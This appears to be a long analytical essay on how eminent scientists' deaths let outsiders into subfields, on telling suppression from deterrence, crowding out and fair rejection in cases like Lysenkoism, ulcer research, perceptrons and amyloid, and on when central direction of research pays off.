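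The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same path if nobody had died. They followed the same path before the deaths, and they had almost the same number of papers, although Azoulay and colleagues had not matched the groups on these measures. The main results held for both sudden and expected deaths, even though a long illness could have given a scientist time to choose successors.

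### Newcomers replace the collaborators

Collaborators' papers fell by 20.7 per cent after the death, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Both changes grew over time, and within five years the extra papers from non-collaborators made up for those the collaborators no longer wrote. The number of grants supporting collaborators' papers fell by 23 per cent, while the number supporting other people's papers rose by 12 per cent.

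In a subfield that would have produced 100 papers had the scientist lived, collaborators would have written about 11 and other people 89. After the death, collaborators write about two fewer papers and the others nearly eight more, so the total rises by between five and six. The direct estimate of the rise in all papers was 5.2 per cent, but the margin of error was wide enough that there may have been no overall rise.

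The 8.6 per cent is an average difference in output over the years after the death. Undark's *Do the Deaths of Top Scientists Make Way for New Growth?* mistakenly described it as annual growth, which would make the effect very large within a decade. In a simpler version of the calculation, non-collaborators published 0.4 extra papers per subfield per year, compared with an average of 3.3. Each scientist had about seven subfields, so each death brought roughly three extra papers a year.

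These extra papers were unusually influential. Non-collaborators published 38 per cent more papers that later ranked in the most-cited 1 per cent of their year, 26 per cent more between the 95th and 99th percentiles, and 13 per cent more between the 75th and 95th. Their output of papers below the 75th percentile did not clearly change. The 38 per cent is an increase on a small number of papers, but the increases grew steadily with citation rank, so a few lucky successes are unlikely to explain the result.

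The extra papers dealt with the field's central questions, and the increase was concentrated in the half of papers whose topics were closest to the dead scientist's own. But their authors used different sources. The number of papers that cited nothing else in the subfield rose by 14 per cent, while the number that cited at least some of it did not increase. The number that never cited the dead scientist rose by 16 per cent, twice the increase among papers that did. The new work also drew more on recent research.

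Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. Most of them had already built careers on other topics. Azoulay and colleagues had expected rivals within the subfield to take over and were surprised that outsiders did. The researchers could identify only authors who worked at American medical schools or had grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), so they must have counted some foreign collaborators as non-collaborators. If those people also published less after the death, the true rise among non-collaborators was larger than 8.6 per cent.

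Azoulay and colleagues found that the outsiders' papers were not especially disruptive, as measured by the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. Li, Lin and Wu (2025) offer a possible reason in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?* In 41 million papers, they found that work combining distant areas of knowledge was less disruptive than average. Such papers tended to apply a dominant idea to new topics, whereas disruptive papers usually replaced a leading idea within its own topic. An outsider who brings new methods to a field's usual questions may therefore change the field's direction without refuting earlier work.

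### Why outsiders had stayed away

Few of the eminent scientists held official posts that would have let them keep outsiders out by controlling grants or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge NIH grant applications, and another three edited journals. Leaving these six out of the analysis hardly changed the results, so control through such posts cannot explain the rise.

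Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders had mostly been reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. If so, the deaths of the most eminent scientists should make the most difference, and they did. In the half of subfields where the scientist who died had received the most grant money, outsiders' papers rose by 18 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in the other half. The increases were 13 and 4 per cent when subfields were divided by the scientist's citations, and 12 and 6 per cent when they were divided by the scientist's number of papers. Chance could easily account for the last of these gaps. It is a less likely explanation for the gap in grants, but the death of a well-funded scientist may also leave more money for everyone else.

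The people a scientist leaves behind may matter too. For subfields where the scientist had been among the more highly cited half, Azoulay and colleagues compared how much outsiders' papers rose under different conditions:

| Characteristic of the subfield before the death | Lower half | Upper half |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the papers' topics | 22% | 7% |
| Share of citations that stay within the subfield | 17% | 10% |
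| Tendency of coauthors to work with one another's coauthors | 14% | 7% |
| Editorials written by the scientist's collaborators | 16% | 9% |
| Collaborators on NIH grant panels | 14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

Outsiders were slower to enter subfields that were close-knit or where the scientist's collaborators had influence over funding and publication. Azoulay and colleagues could not get lists of editorial boards, so they used the number of editorials people wrote to infer who was an editor. All six comparisons point in the same direction, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The figure of −8 per cent comes from only about a tenth of these subfields and is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) therefore goes too far when it describes the influx as absent wherever collaborators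 kept such power. The estimates for editorials and funding still show outsiders' papers rising by about 9 per cent.

The timing of a scientist's death has little to do with how promising the subfield is, so the overall changes in publishing afterwards are good evidence of what the death caused. But the comparisons by eminence, cohesion and collaborators' power are correlations. Eminent scientists may work in subfields that would have attracted outsiders for other reasons, and collaborators may win more grants where the existing approach is still producing good results.

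Azoulay and colleagues ruled out official control, and partly on that basis they infer that eminent scientists deter outsiders. Nobody asked the newcomers why they had entered the field or whether they knew about the death. Undark raises the possibility that journal editors, receiving fewer papers from the usual authors, accepted more from new ones. Eminent scientists also write anonymous reviews and give informal advice, which lists of panel members and editors would not record. The evidence that a scientist's presence keeps outsiders away is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does so by discouraging them.

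Discouragement is still a plausible reason. Zollman told Undark that scientists have far more ideas than time to pursue them. They may reasonably drop one that would take years of argument to get accepted. The physicist Aaron Clauset added that a famous scientist can be powerful without doing anything, because many other people have invested in the success of her ideas.

### Gains in one subfield and losses in another

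The outsiders' total output of papers and grants did not rise, so their new work in the subfield replaced work they would otherwise have done elsewhere. The increase in good papers in the subfield may therefore not have increased the number of good papers overall. Nobody can tell whether science gained, because the papers the outsiders gave up were never written and can't be compared with the ones they wrote.

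The subfields that grew most were those where the scientist's group had been losing momentum before the death, which makes it more likely that the change of direction was useful. Yet the effect came mainly from the deaths of relatively young scientists. The estimated effect for older scientists was small and imprecise. This fits badly with the usual picture of Planck's principle, in which very old scientists do the most to hold a field back. Perhaps many of them had already lost their influence.

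Azoulay and colleagues ended their 2015 working paper by criticising eminent scientists, who they wrote tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published version, they declined to draw policy conclusions. A scientist's last few years may be a poor guide to a whole career, and these scientists had probably done much more good than harm. In a new field, somebody who controls entry can help people to build on shared methods instead of starting again with each paper. The prospect of leading a field may also persuade young scientists to take risks. Some of the newcomers will become eminent, and their fields may later go through the same decline.

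### Age, position and breadth

In *Aging Scientists and Slowed Advance*, Cui, Wu and Evans (2022) re-examined the link between age and resistance using a much larger collection of papers. They followed about a million scientists with careers of at least 20 years. The average age of the papers a scientist cited rose by about a month with each year of their career. Older scientists also criticised other people's work more often, especially work by younger authors. Topics turned over more slowly in fields with more older scientists, and the ageing usually came before the slowdown. Cui and colleagues say they cannot identify the cause.

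A 2026 version of this research covered 12.5 million scientists. Steimer (2026) reports in *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that older scientists were better at connecting previously separate ideas but less likely to replace established ones. Evans, one of the researchers, told Steimer that older scientists "actively fight against" new ideas. His claim goes further than the citation data support, because a paper that criticises younger colleagues may be defending an old theory or may be right.

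Changing fields seems to reduce the effect of age. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, measured how quickly scientists enter new fields as they publish more. They assumed that the number of fields grows in proportion to N^β, where N is the number of papers and β is higher for people with wider interests. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon had a β of 0.72, so a hundredfold increase in his papers would multiply his number of fields by about 28. For a specialist physicist with a β of 0.23, the same increase would multiply it by only about three.

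Among scientists with careers of at least 40 years, the most wide-ranging quarter were about as likely to write a highly disruptive paper late in their careers as the most specialised quarter were at the start. Disruptiveness still declined with age in every group. People who move between fields may be more adventurous to begin with, in which case telling a specialist to change subject might achieve little.

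The strength of these findings depends on the disruption index, which is disputed. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) re-examined the link between age and innovation using other measures and called for researchers to reconsider what the index captures. It is also unclear whether age itself causes resistance. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of the rise of deep learning, argues that established scientists' position and influence often matter more than their age alone. That fits the evidence that the deaths of younger eminent scientists made the most difference.

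These studies describe how scientists' own work changes over a career and do not repeat the comparison of subfields before and after a death. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023) does not repeat it either. It reused the 2019 subfields to study a different question and controlled for the deaths. The evidence that outsiders enter after a death therefore comes mainly from one large study of American life science.

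### Fields that depend on expensive equipment

A biologist with a new idea can often start work with a small laboratory and a modest grant. According to Inside Higher Ed, this was one reason Azoulay chose to study the life sciences, and he thought the findings might extend to other sciences with low material costs. Outsiders in those sciences can enter a subfield without permission from the people already in it.

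Where research needs costly, specialised equipment, Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to succeed the eminent scientist, because the rules for using the equipment are likely to favour them. A physicist who needs time on a particle accelerator cannot simply start work when its leading user dies, and AI researchers who need pooled computing power could be in the same position. The closest case in the 2019 data was the 10 per cent of subfields that relied heavily on clinical trials, which often need large shared organisations. The changes there were about the same size as elsewhere, but there were too few of these subfields for the result to be reliable. Azoulay and colleagues also leave open whether their findings apply to research in companies, where the market partly determines which approaches continue.

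## Telling suppression from deterrence, crowding out and fair rejection

Outsiders published more papers in a subfield after an eminent life scientist died, which suggests that these scientists had been keeping people away. But we can't infer from an average over thousands of subfields why any particular idea disappeared. An idea's supporters often blame powerful opponents, who tend to reply that the idea was bad or that there was no money for it, and each side is sometimes right.

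Suppression means that someone who controls money, jobs, equipment or publication stops people from pursuing an approach, without giving it the hearing that rival approaches get. Deterrence means that people avoid an approach because of an eminent rival's standing. Crowding out means that resources go to something else, although nobody intends the approach to disappear. Fair rejection means that the approach loses on the evidence available at the time.

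| Explanation | What to look for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | People tried to do the work, and a gatekeeper stopped them by a stricter standard than the favoured approach had to meet | Proposals of equal quality did equally well whichever approach they followed |
| Deterrence | People who had the means did not try, and newcomers arrive once the eminent rival has gone, without new evidence or money | Many people applied and failed |
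| Crowding out | Proposals got good marks but fell just below the cut-off, and the work revives when budgets grow | Budgets grow and the approach still gets nothing |
| Fair rejection | Contrary results came before the decline, and researchers with nothing to gain from the approach's failure gave it up too | Nobody had tested the part of the approach that mattered |

Knowing whether an idea was true is not enough to tell which explanation is right, because a committee can fairly reject a true idea if the decisive evidence does not exist yet, and it can also block a false idea unfairly. Suppression can happen in good faith, as when a gatekeeper sincerely believes that an approach is worthless and therefore never reads the proposals properly.

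The explanations can also overlap. If a few well-known refusals deter other people from applying, the archives will contain few refusals even though suppression started the decline.

### Soviet genetics

The clearest case of suppression is Soviet genetics under Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who denied that genes exist and believed that plants could inherit changes their parents had acquired. Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky (2019), in *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*, trace his rise to his proposal to chill the seeds of winter crops so that farmers could sow them in spring. In 1929 several plant scientists called this promising and advised thorough testing, but in 1931 the government, facing a crisis in agriculture, ordered farms to adopt it. By 1935 the technique had proved laborious, and sometimes harmful because fewer seeds germinated. Lysenko blamed enemies and promised to produce new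 crop varieties in two or three years, when geneticists said they needed four or five.

Stalin's government controlled scientists' posts and publications, and could have them imprisoned or killed. Between 1936 and 1938 it executed 12 of the 52 full members of the national academy of agricultural sciences, and Lysenko became the academy's president in 1938. The police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading geneticist, in 1940, and he died in prison in 1943. Even so, geneticists continued to teach and to criticise Lysenko until August 1948, when the academy held a week-long session on biology.

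Lysenko (1948), in *Lysenko on the Situation in Biological Science*, began a speech at the session by announcing that the party's Central Committee "has examined my report and approved it". The session still resembled a scientific debate in some ways. The botanist Petr Zhukovskii doubited that grafting one plant onto another could change heredity, and suspected that stray pollen explained Lysenko's results. Lysenko answered him in the same speech, using tomatoes he had brought. He argued that cross-pollination between his two varieties would have given red fruit in the first generation, but some of his plants had yellow fruit. Other botanists could have checked this by repeating the experiment.

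Only eight of the 56 speakers had defended genetics. Three of them recanted at once and nearly all the others later. That autumn, universities and colleges dismissed 127 teachers, including 66 professors. The authorities also destroyed textbooks and the geneticists' mutant strains, so anyone who still wanted to produce contrary evidence no longer had the material to do it.

The evidence at the time favoured the geneticists, whose wheat and rye varieties farmers had already sown on millions of hectares. Lysenko promised Stalin a wheat that would yield 15,000 kilograms per hectare, when ordinary wheat yielded 700 to 800. Most scientists beyond the reach of the Soviet state rejected his ideas, though some in Japan took them seriously until the mid-1950s.

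Complaints of persecution would have been a poor guide to who was suppressing whom. Nearly all of Lysenko's supporters at the session complained that geneticists had oppressed them, but the dismissals of geneticists show that Lysenko's side had the power to suppress the other.

Some genetics continued in disguise. Pavel Lukianenko, who had used genetic methods to breed a rust-resistant wheat, told the session that he had relied on Lysenko's kind of biology. After Stalin's death in 1953, physicists protected geneticists more openly. The authorities had earlier dropped a planned session condemning quantum physics and relativity because they needed physicists for nuclear weapons. In 1955 more than 300 scientists, including leaders of the nuclear and space programmes, signed a letter demanding an end to Lysenko's dominance. From 1956, genetics laboratories opened inside physics institutes.

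Genetics returned to the curriculum only after the party removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, had also backed Lysenko. The evidence had been against Lysenko for decades, and the discovery of DNA's structure had made his ideas look absurd even to people outside biology, but his loss of political protection was the change that mattered. It also helped that physicists had their own laboratories and political standing. In a single directed project, there might be nobody outside the leadership who has either.

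### Bacteria and ulcers

The bacterial explanation of ulcers disappeared without anything like this. Radomski and colleagues searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. Researchers had therefore largely abandoned the idea before 1954, when Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people.

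Palmer's study was misleading because he used a stain unsuited to detecting spiral bacteria. Two researchers he cited, Freedberg and Barron, had already warned about this. His result may have reassured people that they were missing nothing, but it can't have caused a decline that had already happened.

Part of that decline was fair rejection. Early in the century Edward Rosenow had argued that streptococci from infected teeth, tonsils and sinuses caused ulcers, and he recommended removing the infected tissue surgically. Other researchers could not reproduce his results, and doctors noticed that people could have such infections and stay healthy. By 1940 his theory had lost credibility.

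Doctors also had treatments based on rival explanations. In the 1940s surgeons began cutting the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion, and this seemed to work. Others studied stress, especially after ulcers became common among soldiers in the Second World War. A young doctor could choose either subject without anyone steering her away from bacteria, so crowding out probably explains much of the decline as well.

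Yet the failure of Rosenow's theory was weak evidence against other bacterial theories. Šešelja and Straßer argue in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease* that the bacterial hypothesis still deserved work in the 1950s. Supporters had possible answers to the main objections, including a silver stain that Freedberg and Barron had recommended. Researchers kept reporting bacteria in stomachs before and after Palmer's study, but nearly all believed that healthy stomachs were sterile and treated the bacteria as accidental. That belief was the main source of resistance to the hypothesis. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall reopened the question in the 1980s when they discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that causes most ulcers.

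Nobody seems to have controlled the whole field, but the published papers cannot rule out suppression. Radomski and colleagues suggest looking at funding applications from the period. If the files contain many proposals to study bacteria that reviewers rated highly but funders refused, the history will need revising. If they contain hardly any, either few people wanted to do the work or few dared to.

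### Neural networks after *Perceptrons*

In the late 1950s, with funding from the US Office of Naval Research, Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early neural network that learned by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert preferred symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate symbols according to explicit rules. Their 1969 book *Perceptrons* was a mathematical study of what perceptrons could not do, and many people blame it for the near-disappearance of neural networks from AI in the 1970s. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert complained that the standard history had made him a character in a fairy tale.

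The timing does not fit the popular story well. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, interviewed many of the people involved and found that the field was already in crisis by the mid-1960s. Of the three main American groups, one had moved on to antennas and signal processing, and another ran out of money for neural networks in 1966 and switched to robotics within symbolic AI. Only Rosenblatt's group was still working on perceptrons when the book came out, although Minsky had been making many of the book's arguments in public for years.

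The evidence against the simplest perceptrons was good. A machine with one layer of adjustable connections might learn to recognise a square on the left of its field of view and then fail to recognise the same square on the right. Rosenblatt admitted this, and in 1962 he published a list of fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train networks with more layers.

Minsky and Papert proved limits only for machines with one layer. They called their pessimism about larger networks an "intuitive judgement". Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that the potential of perceptrons was still mostly unexplored, but by then few researchers were left to explore it. The rejection of the simple perceptron was therefore fair, but researchers also abandoned multilayer networks, which were largely untested.

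Minsky and Papert wanted to stop the work. Papert later admitted that there had been "some hostility" behind their research and that they had thought money was going to waste. But publishing a correct proof is not suppression, whatever the motive, as long as others have the means to answer it.

Rosenblatt had less and less money to fund a response. Marvin Denicoff, who funded such research at the Office of Naval Research, said grants there were around $40,000 or $50,000 in the 1960s. ARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions, and it had chosen symbolic AI. Denicoff said Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book appeared, because he was not offering a large practical benefit. Growth in American science funding slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget then required Pentagon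 research to have direct military relevance.

Most, but not all, of this looks like crowding out. ARPA may never have given neural networks an equal hearing, and Olazaran found little documentation of Rosenblatt's funding that could show whether it did. There are also signs of deterrence. In the 1970s Paul Werbos worked out a way to train multilayer networks but met considerable resistance to using it that way. Minsky recalled that ten years had passed without another significant paper on perceptrons, which he attributed to the book leaving no easy problems for students.

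Work on neural networks continued in Europe, Japan and a few American universities, often as brain science or psychology. A meeting in California in 1979 brought together researchers who had barely known of each other's work. In 1986 several of them published back-propagation, the training method the field had lacked. The Office of Naval Research had helped fund their group.

More money in 1965 might not have made neural networks succeed much sooner. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at the Office of Naval Research, thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. *The Perceptron Controversy*, an online discussion of the case, similarly argues that networks needed more silicon than anyone could have afforded. That is a good reason to doubt that neural networks could have succeeded 20 years earlier, but a weaker reason to think nobody could have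 developed Werbos's method in the 1970s.

Olazaran would not accept fair rejection as an explanation. He argues that evidence is always open to interpretation, so one side's technical superiority is a result of how a controversy ends and never the cause of that ending. The history he recounts makes this hard to believe. The proofs about one-layer machines were correct without any help from allies or funding agencies, which Minsky and Papert needed only to persuade people that the proofs discredited the whole field.

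### Amyloid and its rivals

What happened to rival theories of Alzheimer's disease is harder to classify, partly because the main theory, the amyloid hypothesis, is still in dispute. According to this hypothesis, a build-up of the protein amyloid-beta in the brain starts the disease. Researchers had good reasons to study it, because amyloid-beta forms the plaques that pathologists find in patients' brains, and mutations affecting its production cause rare inherited forms of the disease.

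Much of the public money came through the National Institute on Aging, whose founding director, Robert Butler, had campaigned to make Alzheimer's a national priority. He used to tell Congress that it was "the polio of geriatrics" (APM Reports, 2019). Presenting Alzheimer's as one disease that could be cured attracted scientists and money, and may also have made a single-cause theory more appealing.

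Leading Alzheimer's researchers advised funders and reviewed each other's proposals and papers, though no single person controlled the field. The Free Press quotes a 2019 investigation by the science writer Sharon Begley, who interviewed more than two dozen scientists working outside the dominant theory. They said the theory's supporters had held back alternatives for decades, and several called the people in charge "a cabal". Some scientists kept working on other ideas, including Ruth Itzhaki at the University of Manchester, who studied whether a herpes virus contributes to the disease.

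Dennis Selkoe, a prominent amyloid researcher, denied any deliberate attempt to block other approaches. He blamed low public funding from the 1980s through the 2000s. If he is right, the other approaches were crowded out. He also conceded that the field would be further ahead if research had been broader, though his colleague Paul Aisen disagreed.

Interviews cannot settle whether proposals were suppressed or fairly rejected, because disappointed applicants rarely know how their proposals ranked and leading reviewers may not notice their own preferences. A better test would be to have scientists from outside the field rate the quality of old proposals in the funders' files. Researchers could then check whether amyloid proposals had won more often than others with the same rating. If a shortage of money was the only problem, the alternatives' success rate should have recovered as budgets grew.

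Many people look to the drug trials for an answer instead. A Cochrane review of 17 trials of antibodies against amyloid-beta, with 20,342 participants, found a "trivial" effect on thinking and severity of dementia at 18 months, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Amyloid-targeting Alzheimer’s drugs ‘probably’ not effective* (2026). Many Alzheimer's researchers objected because 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or that companies had withdrawn (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The average is therefore a poor guide to how well the best drugs work. Trials in people who already have symptoms also don't show what would happen if doctors removed amyloid 15 years earlier, when the damage may be starting.

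These results have reopened the question of how much money should go to amyloid research, but they are almost irrelevant to whether reviewers treated rival approaches fairly. If the antibodies had cured the disease, a reviewer who had refused to read a good proposal on viruses would still have acted unfairly. The disappointing results also don't mean a neglected approach would have worked, because drugs aimed at other mechanisms have failed too.

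### The outsiders nobody remembers

Histories of rejected ideas are mostly about ideas that turned out to be right. Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize, while few people outside medical history have heard of Rosenow, whose bacterial theory of ulcers also met opposition. Denicoff had often heard researchers say they would have succeeded with one more year or one more million dollars, but most of those researchers never became case studies.

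Studying only the ideas that proved right can make good judgement look like obstruction. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 unorthodox ideas are right, and that leading scientists oppose 60 per cent of the right ones and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. A historian who collected only the 50 right ideas would find that leaders had opposed most of them. But only 30 of the 885 ideas they opposed were right (about 3 per cent), compared with 20 of the 115 they did not oppose (about 17 per cent). Their opposition was a useful sign that an idea was wrong, though it could still do serious harm if it ended work on the 30 that were right.

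Selection bias can also hide mistaken rejections. Radomski and colleagues consider it rare for a whole field to abandon a good theory too early, and name Mendel's genetics, continental drift and bacterial ulcers as the most prominent examples. But a theory can join that list only if someone later revives it, so nobody knows how many other good theories were abandoned and never revived.

A fair sample would have to start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every proposal a funder received in a given year. It would include the successful proposals, the refused ones and those a leader protected against majority opinion, because a sample of refusals alone could show only the harm leaders do. Judges would then assess each proposal on the evidence available at the time, preferably without knowing what happened later. Hiding the outcome would be difficult for ulcers or neural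 networks and much easier for obscure proposals. The sample would also have to be large. If one approach in 20 is right, a sample of 200 would contain only about ten that are, too few to compare different kinds of leadership.

Deterred researchers never send in a proposal, so somebody would still have to ask young scientists which topics they had considered and why they had dropped them. Nobody can observe what the refused work would have achieved either, but a funder could find out for a few cases by funding a random sample of rejected proposals and comparing their results with those of the proposals its reviewers preferred.

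## When central scientific direction works better than many independent efforts

A leadership that can stop an approach everywhere can also pay for one that no university or company would risk its money on. The case for giving it that much power rests on five premises: research may need expensive shared equipment, its tasks may have to fit together, the leader may judge better than her colleagues, there may be a clear test of success, and independent groups may waste money duplicating each other's work. All five are sometimes true, but they justify different amounts of control.

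### What each premise justifies

Some equipment is too expensive for anyone but a government or a very large company. According to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), one of the wartime plants that processed uranium for the atomic bomb cost $500 million and needed 12,000 people to run it. A hundred professors with $5 million each could not have built it. But scientists who disagree can share equipment, as astronomers do with telescopes, and the committee that allots telescope time does not tell them what to conclude. The cost of equipment is therefore a good reason for central ownership, but a much weaker one for central control of what people study.

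Bomb designers need to know how much material the factories will deliver, and the people building the factories need to know how much a bomb will take. In October 1942, scientists told General Leslie Groves, the new head of the bomb project, that their estimate of the material needed for a bomb might be wrong by a factor of ten. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) recounts that Groves compared himself to a caterer told to expect anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. Somebody had to keep the plans consistent while the estimate changed. Still, once teams agree on what they will deliver to one another, each can choose how to produce it.

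The premise about the leader's judgement is harder to establish. In the ten-person star network, listening mostly to the hub helped only if she was about 2.7 times as precise as a colleague, and people rarely know how precise their leader is. Luck may explain much of her record. The record also comes from problems that somebody has already solved, which may not resemble the next one.

A clear test of success exposes a leader's mistakes. A bomb, for example, either explodes or doesn't, regardless of anyone's reputation. Such a test makes central direction less dangerous but no more useful, because independent teams would learn just as much from it. If the only clear test comes when the money has run out, the leader learns she was wrong too late to do anything about it.

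*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* describes a model in which some duplication is worth paying for because it raises the chance that somebody will succeed, but competing firms may duplicate too much. A director could cancel the excess if she could recognise it. Competing designs for the same device look wasteful once one has succeeded, and repeating an experiment looks wasteful from the start, even though the repeat may be the only check on the first result.

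None of this implies that everyone should work on the approach the leader likes best. Philosophers and economists have partly answered the separate question of how a director should divide her staff.

### Dividing the staff between two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagined a philosopher-monarch who can see how promising every method is and can tell every scientist what to work on. The monarch's chemists want to find the structure of an important molecule, either from X-ray images or by guessing and building models. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more promising, so all the chemists use them. They never find the structure, because only model building could have revealed it.

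In the simplest version of Kitcher's model, n people using a method have a probability p(1 − e^(−kn)) of finding the answer, where p is the chance that the method would succeed with unlimited staff and k measures how quickly extra people help. Each new person adds less than the one before. Kitcher assumes that at most one method can succeed, so the overall chance of success is the sum of the methods' chances. He also assumes that everyone will recognise the right answer when they see it.

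Suppose there are N = 20 chemists, k is 0.1, and p is 0.6 for X-rays and 0.3 for models. The best number to put on X-rays is (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂)/(2k), or about 13. The table compares this with two other ways of dividing the chemists. The last column gives the chance of success if everybody has swapped the two values of p, so that models are really the better method.

| How chemists choose | X-rays | Models | Chance of success | Chance if models are really better |
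|---|---|---|---|---|
| All use the method that looks better | 20 | 0 | 52% | 26% |
| Each seeks the best chance of a prize | 18 | 2 | 56% | 36% |
| A director divides them | 13 | 7 | 59% | 52% |

Scientists competing for a prize spread out across methods without being told to. Kitcher assumes that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of the prize, so each person's chance is smaller when a method is crowded. When all 20 chemists are using X-rays, one who switches to models raises her own chance from 2.6 to 2.9 per cent. After two have switched, nobody else gains by switching. Competition therefore moves some chemists to the second method, but fewer than a director would assign.

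The director does only three percentage points better than the prize-seekers if everyone has judged the methods correctly, but 16 points better if everyone is wrong. In this example, dividing the staff helps as much as good judgement, because a director who divides her staff but is wrong about which method is better has the same chance of success, 52 per cent, as a community that puts everyone on the right one.

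In Kitcher's second version, a method makes slow progress until enough people work on it, so one person may achieve little alone. Suppose two methods have at most a 50 and a 40 per cent chance of success, and each needs eight people to reach that chance. If all 20 chemists use the better method, each has a 2.5 per cent chance of winning the prize. A chemist who switched alone would have a 1.7 per cent chance, so nobody switches. If four switched together, each of them would have a 5 per cent chance, and the community's chance of success would rise from 50 to 70 per cent.

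Kitcher concluded that "a certain amount of local autocracy" can help, because the head of a laboratory can move a whole group at once. This supports having several laboratory heads who can disagree, rather than just one. But a small field can sometimes do better if everyone works on the same thing. If a field has 20 people and each of two methods needs all of them to reach its full chance of success, splitting them evenly gives a 45 per cent chance of success, compared with 50 per cent when everyone uses the better method.

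Real directors cannot judge a method's chances as accurately as the monarch in Kitcher's model. Kitcher replied that scientists often have a rough sense that a method is overcrowded or needs more people, and that the exact probabilities idealise this. Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon criticised his model and built a different kind. *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes their model, in which scientists explore a landscape of possible approaches and learn what each is worth only by trying it. *Diversity and the division of cognitive labor*, a review of such models, says that many of the benefits of dividing up research come from differences among the researchers. A director who hired only people who agreed with her would have to order someone to work on the other method, and that person might not try very hard.

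### Paying to find out

A director who does not know which approach is best can gather some evidence before committing to one. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) argued for running several projects side by side during the early, cheap stages of development. Nelson, an economist at RAND, which advised the US Air Force, used the example of a new fighter aircraft in a 1961 version. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) works through the calculation.

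Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40 per cent chance that the design turns out to be good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it is poor, and finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force can test several designs at once and finish a good one if it finds any. On average, the results are:

| Prototypes tested at once | Cost | Time | Cost, counting $1 million for each month |
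|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |

The second prototype lowers the chance of having only poor designs from 60 to 36 per cent. Since a poor design costs $50 million more to finish, this saves $12 million on average, so the prototype pays for itself even without counting the time saved. The third saves only $7.2 million, so it is worth its $10 million cost only because it also makes the aircraft available about four months earlier.

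Scherer objects that Nelson left out the option of testing designs one after another. If the Air Force stopped at the first good design and tested at most three, it would spend $80.4 million on average, less than under any of the parallel plans, but the work would take 65.7 months. Testing all three at once is better only if a month's delay costs more than about $540,000. The second team can also use what the first found out, which strengthens the case for testing one at a time. Nelson's argument is strongest when the work is urgent.

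It also assumes that the designs succeed or fail independently. Using three teams reduces risk only to the extent that their designs could fail for different reasons. If one shared flaw would make all three designs poor, and its absence would make all three good, testing them together would cost $110 million and finish no sooner than testing one.

Nelson thought parallel projects most clearly worthwhile when the hoped-for advance is large, nobody can tell which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. His argument requires somebody with enough money to start several designs and the authority to stop most of them, but one organisation need not do all the work. An air force can pay rival companies to build the prototypes, and Nelson warned against condemning independent and competing efforts as wasteful.

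### The Manhattan Project

The American project to build an atomic bomb was centrally directed but pursued several methods at once. A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium, or plutonium, which scientists hoped to make in a reactor. Nobody had yet raised the share of uranium-235, a process called enrichment, on an industrial scale. In May 1942 a committee considered three methods of enrichment (gaseous diffusion, centrifuges and electromagnetic separation) as well as the reactor. The chemist James Conant, one of the project's leaders, had warned that whoever dropped some of the methods at that stage might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The committee could not decide which method was best, so it recommended developing all four as fast as possible.

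Expert opinion in the following months justified his caution. That autumn the electromagnetic method was ahead, and the committee considered pursuing it alone until Conant talked the others out of it. A review in late November ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that the electromagnetic method could produce enough uranium for a weapon. The leaders dropped the centrifuge because its parts kept failing from vibration, but they kept the rest. According to Scherer, the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943.

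By spring 1944 both surviving enrichment methods were in trouble. Short circuits had shut down the first electromagnetic unit, and the gaseous diffusion plant still had no usable barrier, a membrane with millions of microscopic holes per square inch. Help came from thermal diffusion, which the physicist Philip Abelson was developing. The bomb project's leaders had passed it over in 1942, concluding that it would take too long to contribute much. Abelson kept going because the US Navy, which President Roosevelt had excluded from the project, paid for his work.

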